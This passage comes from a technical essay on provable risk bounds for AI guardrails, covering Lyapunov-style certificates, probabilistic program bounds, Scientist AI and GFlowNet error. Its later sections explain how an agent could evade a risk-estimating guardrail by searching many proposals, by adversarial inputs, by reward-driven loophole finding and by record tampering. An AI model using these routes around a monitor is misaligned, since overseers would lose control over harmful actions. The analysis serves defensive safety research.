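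The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most V(start). If that probability were 0.2, for example, the harmful outcomes alone would contribute at least 0.2 to the average of V, and that average can't exceed V(start).

Suppose a tank's pressure starts at 0 on some scale. Each minute it rises by one unit with probability 0.1 or falls by one with probability 0.9, and harm occurs if it reaches 6. Take V(x) = 9^(x−6), which is positive everywhere and equals 1 at x = 6. Its average after one step from x is

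0.1 × 9^(x−5) + 0.9 × 9^(x−7) = (0.9 + 0.1) × 9^(x−6) = 9^(x−6),

so the third condition holds with equality. The probability of ever reaching 6 from 0 is therefore at most V(0) = 9⁻⁶ = 1/531,441. The proof covers infinitely many pressures and unlimited time, and anyone can check it by hand.

The third condition also shows when such a proof fails. Suppose a valve keeps the pressure at 0 whenever it would otherwise fall below 0. The average of V after a step from 0 is then 1.8 × 9⁻⁶, which is more than V(0). No function could prove a small bound here, because the pressure can start again from 0 any number of times and is certain to reach 6 eventually.

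A bound for a limited period is still possible. The average of V rises by at most 0.8 × 9⁻⁶ per minute, so the risk over a day of 1,440 minutes is at most (1 + 1,152) / 531,441, or about 0.0022. The exact risk is about 0.0019.

### Training a network to be the certificate

For complicated systems, nobody may be able to guess a suitable formula for V, so researchers train a neural network to serve as V. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a learner proposes a network and a checking program looks for states where it breaks the conditions. The learner trains on those states and tries again. If the checking program accepts the certificate, the bound holds regardless of how the network was trained. The AI system's policy can also be a neural network.

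The state is continuous, so the program can't check every point. It checks a grid and adds a safety margin to cover the space between grid points. The margin depends on how steeply V can change, and strong guarantees need steep functions. Badings and colleagues scale V to be at most 1 at the start, so certifying success with probability 99.9999% requires V to be at least a million in unsafe states. They therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. This change and better estimates of steepness let them verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

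The number of grid cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. At 100 cells per dimension, a system with two dimensions has 10,000 cells, and one with six has a trillion. Researchers have mostly tested grid-based certificates on systems with only a few dimensions, such as a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed. A certificate for a whole factory or hospital would need a method that scales much better.

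*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) finds that neural certificates give tighter upper bounds than linear ones. In the pressure example, a straight line is a poor choice because any line that rises towards 6 is negative at low enough pressures. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that change continuously, including some with neural controllers.

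*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proposes making certificates from value functions, which reinforcement learning already estimates. A value function gives the total reward a policy can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. The paper proves that, for a suitable reward, subtracting the value function from a constant gives a valid certificate. This could avoid the constrained optimisation used in existing methods, which scales poorly to large or continuous state spaces. However, the theorem covers requirements that hold with probability 1, not a numerical limit on risk, and the experiments used only finite models.

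### Guaranteed bounds for probabilistic programs

Interval arithmetic can bound the answers of probabilistic programs that exact compilers such as Dice and SPPL reject. Suppose a tank's pressure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the probability of harm at pressure x is (x/10)². The exact risk is one third. If we split the range into ten equal intervals and use the highest risk in each, we get an upper bound of 0.385. Using the lowest risk in each gives a lower bound of 0.285. With 100 intervals, the bounds are about 0.338 and 0.328.

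*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) presents GuBPI, a tool that applies this idea to whole programs. GuBPI splits the possible values of each random draw into intervals and tracks the range of possible results. If a loop runs too long, it replaces the remaining iterations with a range that covers everything the loop could still return.

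In one test of GuBPI, a pedestrian is lost on a road up to 3 km from home and walks back and forth at random until they get there. A step counter shows that they walked about 1.1 km, and the task is to infer where they started. Two standard sampling methods gave clearly different answers. After 84 minutes, GuBPI's bounds were tight enough to prove one of those answers wrong.

On a set of simpler programs, GuBPI's bounds were often very tight. For one query, it gave 0.6134 to 0.6135, while an earlier tool gave 0.6126 to 0.6227. For another, GuBPI gave 0.8682 to 0.9666, while the earlier tool gave 0.44 to 3.0956, whose upper bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For some queries, the two tools' supposedly guaranteed bounds contradicted each other, and simulation results were consistent with GuBPI's.

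GuBPI scales poorly to programs with many random quantities. Five quantities with 100 intervals each already produce ten billion combinations. GuBPI also scales poorly to programs with many if-statements, because it has to analyze each path separately.

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) studies programs whose variables are whole numbers. In one example, someone throws a die until it shows a 6, and every throw turns out to be even. The paper's simpler method runs the loop a fixed number of times, then widens the bounds to allow for any outcome of the unfinished runs. After ten throws, the probability that the loop is unfinished and every throw so far was even is 1/59,049. This is small enough to show that the chance of having needed only one throw, given that all were even, is between 0.66663 and 0.66668.

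That method can't give an upper bound on the average number of throws, because the unfinished runs might last very long. A second method looks for a proof that the probability of a run being unfinished shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. It found such a bound for 37 of 43 test programs, and no such bound exists for five of the other six. The table shows bounds on the average result of several programs.

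| Program | Exact average | Proven bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of throws in the die puzzle | 1.5 | 1.499 to 1.501 |
| Collecting five different coupons | about 11.42 | 11.41 to 11.56 |
| Random walk in one dimension | 2 | 1.999 to 2.542 |
| Random walk in two dimensions | unknown | 7.394 to 100.4 |
| Random walk in three dimensions | unknown | 9.443 to 685,000 |
| A test with a very small average (brp_obs) | 4.989 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.989 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.489 × 10⁻⁹ |

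The last row is encouraging for rare harms because the upper bound is only about three times too high. The random walks show that a sound bound can quickly become useless as a model grows.

### Checking a compiled circuit

A developer may have a compiler that is fast but not trustworthy. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, designed a proof format called CPOG that lets a simpler program check the compiled circuit. The checker has to confirm that:

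- the circuit is decomposable and deterministic;
- every case that satisfies the original formula makes the circuit true;
- every case that makes the circuit true satisfies the original formula.

It can then compute P(harm) in one pass. Bryant and colleagues proved in Lean that a checker of this kind is correct. The compiler D4 finished 123 of 180 competition formulas, and a faster, unverified version of the checker confirmed 111 of them completely. Producing and checking the proof typically took 12.5 times as long as compiling. Some proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes.

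For seven more formulas, they could prove that the circuit includes no wrong cases, but not that it includes all the right ones. If the formula describes harm, such a circuit gives only a lower bound on risk. If engineers instead compile the formula for safety, the circuit gives a lower bound on the probability of safety, and subtracting that bound from 1 gives a sound upper bound on P(harm).

Proof formats can contain mistakes. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier format would accept a wrong circuit. Its checker let the compiler add a condition as long as the formula still had a solution. For example, the formula "x₁ or x₃" has six solutions over three variables, but adding "x₂ or not x₃" leaves only four. A malicious compiler could add such a condition to make a risk look a third lower than it is.

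CPOG's checkers have had problems too. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) found that the unverified checker reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates, and that the verified one relied on two unproved lemmas. They removed the dependence on those lemmas and built a tool that turns certificates into Lean theorems. The tool succeeded for 96 of the 180 formulas. In their largest example, they used 7.9 terabytes of certificates to prove the number of 8 by 8 Latin squares, which is about 1.09 × 10²⁰.

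The tool's user must also prove that the formula describes the intended objects. A verifier for an AI system would need a similar proof that the formula matches the world model and the specification. Without that proof, a certificate could be correct for the formula but not apply to the world model or the specification.

### Checking a count by asking questions

The sum-check protocol lets a weak verifier check a count from a powerful but untrusted prover without reading a huge certificate. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced it in 1990. The verifier asks the prover a series of randomly chosen questions.

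The tank's polynomial, p(s, v, o) = s(v + o − vo), equals 1 in the three harmful cases and 0 in the others. Suppose the prover claims that the values of p over all eight cases add up to 3.

1. The prover sends the sum over v and o as a polynomial in s, which is 3s. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and checks that the results add up to 3. It then picks a random value for s, say 5, which gives 15.
2. The prover sets s to 5 and sends the sum over o, which is 5(v + 1). Putting in 0 and 1 gives 5 + 10 = 15, as required. The verifier picks v = 7, which gives 40.
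3. The prover sends p(5, 7, o) = 35 − 30o. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 35 + 5 = 40. The verifier picks o = 2, which gives −25.
4. The verifier computes p(5, 7, 2) itself. The answer is also −25, so it accepts the count.

If the true count is 3 and the prover claims 4, it has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random value almost certainly exposes the difference or forces the prover to send another wrong polynomial in the next round. The verifier detects the last wrong polynomial by evaluating p.

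The verifier does its arithmetic modulo a large prime. For a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, and a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, a false count passes with probability below 10⁻²⁵. This bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, as long as the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices. The verifier needs just 100 rounds and one evaluation of the formula's polynomial.

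The protocol also works for weighted counts, so it can check P(harm). But an honest prover still has to compute sums over exponentially many cases in general, and an AI system that can't compute those sums can't answer the verifier's questions correctly.

### When a sound bound is too loose

Small losses in accuracy can multiply. Suppose an accident requires ten stages, and the verifier's bound on the probability of each stage, given the earlier ones, is twice the true value. The bound on the whole accident is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too high. An action with a true risk of one in a million would get a bound of about one in a thousand, and a verifier with a limit of one in 10,000 would block it.

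Blocking an action isn't always safe, because some systems can't simply stop. If the verifier often blocks harmless actions, operators may raise the limit or switch the verifier off. Extra computation can tighten many bounds, for instance by exploring the branch with the most unexplored probability. It can't tighten a bound that follows from a deliberately cautious world model.

### When no short proof exists

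Some true upper bounds on probabilities in Bayesian networks probably have no short proof. In the network built from a logical formula, P(B = true) is at most 0 exactly when the formula has no solution. If every true upper bound had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, then every formula without a solution would have such a proof that no solution exists.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that begins with P and NP. Its higher levels contain questions with alternating choices, such as whether some design is safe against every attack. If formulas without solutions always had short proofs that they have none, the hierarchy would collapse, meaning that all the higher levels would equal NP. Most experts consider this very unlikely.

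Looser bounds don't avoid the problem for conditional probabilities. In a network based on Leland and Choi's construction, a conditional probability is 0 if a formula has no solution and at least one half if it has one. A short proof that this probability is below 0.49 would therefore prove that the formula has no solution. The sum-check protocol doesn't contradict this, because it relies on random questions and a prover that can answer them, not on a fixed proof.

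AI systems are making proofs much easier to find, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries shows. An AI system might guess a function like 9^(x−6), find a symmetry that divides a calculation into smaller parts, or write the proof that connects a formula to a world model.

A certificate based on D4's output contains the whole compiled circuit. For the safety conditions based on expander graphs, every such circuit is exponentially large, so every certificate of this kind is too, no matter how good the search is.

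A different type of proof may still be short. For example, 101 jobs can't each have their own slot if there are only 100 slots. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution proofs of such facts grow exponentially with the number of slots. Resolution is the proof system behind most satisfiability solvers, but a general language such as Lean can express the short counting argument. AI systems may find many shortcuts like this. However, if the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, no proof language has short proofs of every true bound, so engineers may have to choose a plant design whose bound has a short proof.

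## Learned approximate inference and guarantees that hold only in the limit

Developers can also keep an expressive world model and train a neural network to estimate its probabilities, rather than restrict the model or search for a proof. The network can quickly give an estimate for any query. Its estimates should approach the model's exact probabilities as training continues, but there is usually no proven limit on their error at any given point in training.

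### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm, which is the verifier's basic query.

The system's world model generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data. A theory's posterior is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times smaller. A second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that estimates the average of the theories' answers, weighted by their posteriors. If two theories fit the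 data equally well and only one predicts an accident, the average includes that prediction, whereas ordinary training might select only the theory that predicts no accident.

Bengio and colleagues reject exact inference because summing over every possibility a question leaves open takes too much computation. They also consider Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step between similar explanations, but it can take a very long time to get from one group of good explanations to another. If a network is trained instead, most of the computation happens before the system is in use.

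They also argue for keeping the world model expressive. The rules of Go fit on a page, but perfect play is too hard to compute. The laws of physics are also short, but it is hard to predict a molecule's properties from them. If this pattern is general, allowing only models with tractable exact inference could exclude the simplest correct theory.

However, the system needs inference even to weigh its theories, because it has to calculate how probable the data are under each one. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to underestimate this probability for theories in which inference takes a lot of computation, so the system would favour theories that need less. They compare this preference to chemists using approximations in place of quantum physics. For a verifier, the preference is also a source of bias, because a theory in which accidents arise from complicated interactions could get too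 little weight for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds objects step by step and learns to produce each one with a probability proportional to a given score. For Scientist AI, the objects are theories, and a theory's score is its prior times the probability of the data given the theory. Turning the scores into probabilities requires dividing each one by the sum of all the scores, which is hard to compute.

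Suppose a theory of the tank must specify whether corrosion links the failures of the sensor and the valve, and whether frost can crack the tank. The theory with neither effect scores 6, frost alone scores 2, corrosion alone scores 1, and both together score 1. The two theories without corrosion have 8 of the 10 points, so the network should choose "no corrosion" with probability 8/10. It should then choose "no frost" with probability 6/8, because the theory with neither effect has 6 of those 8 points. The network then produces that theory 6/10 of the time, which is its share of the total score.

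The network doesn't know the total, so it learns an estimate Z along with the choices. If there is only one way to build each theory, a common loss for a theory with score R is

½ (ln(Z × q / R))²,

where q is the probability that the network produces it. With Z = 10, q = 0.5 and R = 6, the loss is about 0.017. If the loss is zero for every theory, q is proportional to R and sampling is exact. *Trajectory balance* (2022) cites a theorem of this kind for a related loss, on the condition that training has some chance of visiting every step.

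Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggest combining networks trained for approximate inference with Monte Carlo methods. One of these, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a population of partly built theories. At each step, it extends every theory, weights each by how well it fits so far, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. As the population grows, the mix of finished theories converges to the posterior. With a small population, the method may drop a theory early if that theory fits well only once it is complete.

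### A bound that covers the true theory

Averaging over theories can hide a danger if the true theory has a low posterior. The 2024 paper therefore looks for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory, whichever one that is. Suppose three theories of the tank remain, each with a prior of at least 0.1.

| Theory | Posterior | P(harm) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components fail independently | 0.90 | 0.00118 | 0.00106 |
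| Corrosion links sensor and valve | 0.09 | 0.0055 | 0.00050 |
| Frost can crack the tank | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00030 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.0019, which is well below a limit of 0.01.

The paper's first bound assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm is at least as pessimistic as the truth. In the table, this rule selects the first theory and gives 0.00118. If the frost theory is true, that figure is about 25 times too low. The theorem allows this because it doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

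The second bound needs neither assumption. A program ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories assigns. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at all times. Like some safety certificates, the proof uses a supermartingale, in this case 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Its expected value never rises, so the posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below the prior.

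In the example, 95% confidence requires α below 0.005. The program then keeps the frost theory and the bound is 0.03, so the plant has to stop. With α = 0.05, the program would drop the frost theory and report a bound of 0.0055, but the theorem would guarantee that bound with a probability of only about one half.

To choose α, engineers need a lower bound on the true theory's prior, and the true theory must be among the candidates. Under Scientist AI's prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the program would have to keep every theory that the data hadn't overwhelmingly ruled out. If a wrong theory of similar length predicts each observation an average of 0.01 bits worse than the true theory does, ruling it out takes about 100,000 observations.

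Keeping several theories helps against tampering. One theory might count harm when it occurs, and another only when the records show it. No data can distinguish them while the records are accurate, so a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the verifier can block even the first attempt.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines. A machine explodes and ends the episode if its reward exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding machines are also the most dangerous. Rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 possible theories. They ran each setting for 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices.

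A guardrail that used the true theory prevented nearly all explosions when the limit on risk per choice was low. At a limit of 0.1 it allowed many, because 25 choices with that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. A guardrail that used the second bound blocked almost every choice when α was close to 0 and very few when α was close to 1. For values in between, it performed much like averaging. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005, so the guarantee applies only where the guardrail is extremely conservative. When α was large and a choice's true risk was 0.5, the bound was usually below that risk.

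With so few theories, a program can calculate the posterior exactly by going through them all. In an expressive world model, the second bound needs three calculations that may be intractable:

- the posterior, which the program needs to rank the theories;
- the probability of harm within each theory it keeps, which is itself #P-hard in general;
- the maximum over those theories.

The 2024 paper lists three open problems: estimating the posterior, finding the cautious theory, and correcting for approximation error. It also notes that the set of theories to keep is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

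### A theorem about honest predictors

A trained network's errors might also follow a pattern that leads to harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) argues that this is unlikely for a version of Scientist AI. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so the network learns to explain what people write without imitating it. Training never rewards the network for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

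The main theorem groups all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction. At every training step, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, and the safety argument depends on whether C and R are small.

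The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error has a probability of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. A network's errors may be far from independent, because a single misconception, such as the belief that slow manipulation is harmless, could cause all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues also accept that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely affect the loss.

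The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours harmful predictors. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could show that R is not small but could not certify that it is.

The paper excludes isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, although in the tank example one mistaken approval is enough to cause harm. It also excludes adversarial queries and deliberate misuse, and leaves open whether the exact posterior would reflect the relevant hazards.

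The paper assumes that the share of queries with an approximation error above a shrinking margin tends to zero as training continues. It leaves measuring the error to future work, and recommends safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. It warns that the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training. The theorem therefore limits the chance of a systematically dangerous predictor, but not the error in any one estimate of risk.

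### Error after a finite amount of training

A guarantee that a risk estimate converges in the limit doesn't limit how wrong the estimate can be today. For example, a program that reports zero risk for its first thousand years and the exact risk after that still converges to the right value.

For GFlowNets, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved a bound that applies when the average loss L is small but not zero. It also depends on a coverage factor κ, which is large if the network's errors lie where training seldom looks. For the loss described above, we can combine their argument with the usual inequality between divergence and total variation distance. A probability averaged over the sampled theories is then off by at most

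√(κL/2).

If L is one in a million, the error is at most 0.0007 when coverage is perfect (κ = 1), but if κ is a million, the bound is 0.7, which is useless for safety. Calculating κ would require knowing where the errors are, which Hu and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

With poor coverage, a network can miss a whole theory and still have an average loss near zero. Suppose a network learns from its own samples and produces the frost theory with probability 10⁻¹² instead of the correct 0.01. It produces the other two theories in the right proportion, and its estimate of Z makes their loss zero. The frost theory has a loss of about 265, but it comes up only once in a trillion samples, so the average loss is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

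This omission lowers the average risk only from 0.0019 to 0.0016, but it lowers the cautious bound from 0.03 to 0.0055, so a verifier with a limit of 0.01 now lets the plant run. Taking the maximum over theories makes a verifier safer if the posterior is right, but the result then depends heavily on not missing a theory.

*Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a GFlowNet that oversamples a region it already fits well and misrepresents other probable regions. In their description of Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where no amount of climbing guarantees that every mountain has been found. They suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss the known ones.

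Longer training removes only part of the error. Hu and colleagues identify a part that doesn't show up in the training signal because the network's form is limited. Their bound on the rest is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. This is close to level 8 on the verifier scale, which requires a formula for what remains uncovered, but engineers can't calculate the quantities in the bound.

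### Agents that search for approved actions

Average accuracy matters much less if an AI system chooses the queries. Suppose the risk limit is 0.01 and the network's estimates are typically off by a factor of two, so that the logarithm of the error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation ln 2. An action with a true risk of 0.1 passes only if the network underestimates its risk by at least a factor of ten, which happens for about one in 2,200 such actions. But if the system can consider 10,000 of them and the errors are independent, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes.

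Small, deliberate changes to an input can mislead a neural network, so an agent doesn't have to search blindly for a guardrail's errors. It can also learn to exploit them without intending to deceive. If developers reward it for useful actions that pass the guardrail, and dangerous actions are often useful, training favours dangerous actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The 2024 oracle paper leaves open how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find such loopholes. Its slot-machine experiment doesn't test this, because the agent never searched for errors and the guardrails used the exact posterior.

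This search also weakens the argument from the honesty paper. Bengio and colleagues argue that finding a rare, harmful pattern requires a signal that shows when the search is getting closer, and they keep that signal out of the predictor's training. But an agent has such a signal at run time if it can see which of its proposals passed or what risk each one was assigned.

With a sound upper bound, the agent has no inference errors of this kind to exploit, but it can still look for actions that are dangerous in reality but safe in the world model.

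Unlikely observations are another possible loophole, because conditioning on them requires the network to estimate a ratio of two tiny numbers. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting queries whose premise is extremely improbable. But a fixed threshold would also reject ordinary observations, because any exact combination of many ordinary sensor readings is extremely improbable. The verifier would have to compare each observation with what is usual for the plant.

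### Limiting the harm from underestimates

Scientist AI could keep learning at run time. For a suspicious query, Bengio and colleagues suggest generating new explanations and artificial examples chosen to reduce the network's uncertainty about that query. This directs computation to the queries where an agent is looking for errors. The new explanations may still omit the theory that matters, and an agent that can keep trying may find another error.

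Engineers can also measure the network's error by comparing its estimates with slower, more reliable ones on a random sample of queries. The result is weak evidence of the network's error on queries that an agent has chosen.

The network can instead guide importance sampling, which weights each sampled theory by R/q to correct the network's errors. As in any importance sampling, a reliable result needs a proven upper bound on the weights. In the example, the frost theory would have about ten billion times the weight of the others but appear only once in a trillion samples.

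Safety margins are simpler. If the network's additive error is at most 0.004 and the limit is 0.01, the verifier should approve only estimates below 0.006. Margins work very well against errors that follow a bell curve. In the example with 10,000 dangerous actions, lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the chance that a given dangerous action passes from one in 2,200 to about one in 65 billion. But the verifier then also blocks half of all actions with a true risk of 0.001. If the network systematically puts the risk of some dangerous actions near zero, no practical margin will block them.

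A tractable model can provide a second check, with the verifier approving an action only if both models' estimates are below the limit. If the two models' errors were independent and as large as in the example, only about one dangerous action in five million would pass both checks. But models trained on the same data may make the same errors, which would make the combined check much less reliable.

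The combination is strongest if the tractable model is a conservative abstraction of the world model, so that exact inference gives a sound upper bound. The network can then block additional actions, for instance because it has learned about a danger the engineers left out, such as frost, but it can't make the verifier approve an action that the bound would block.
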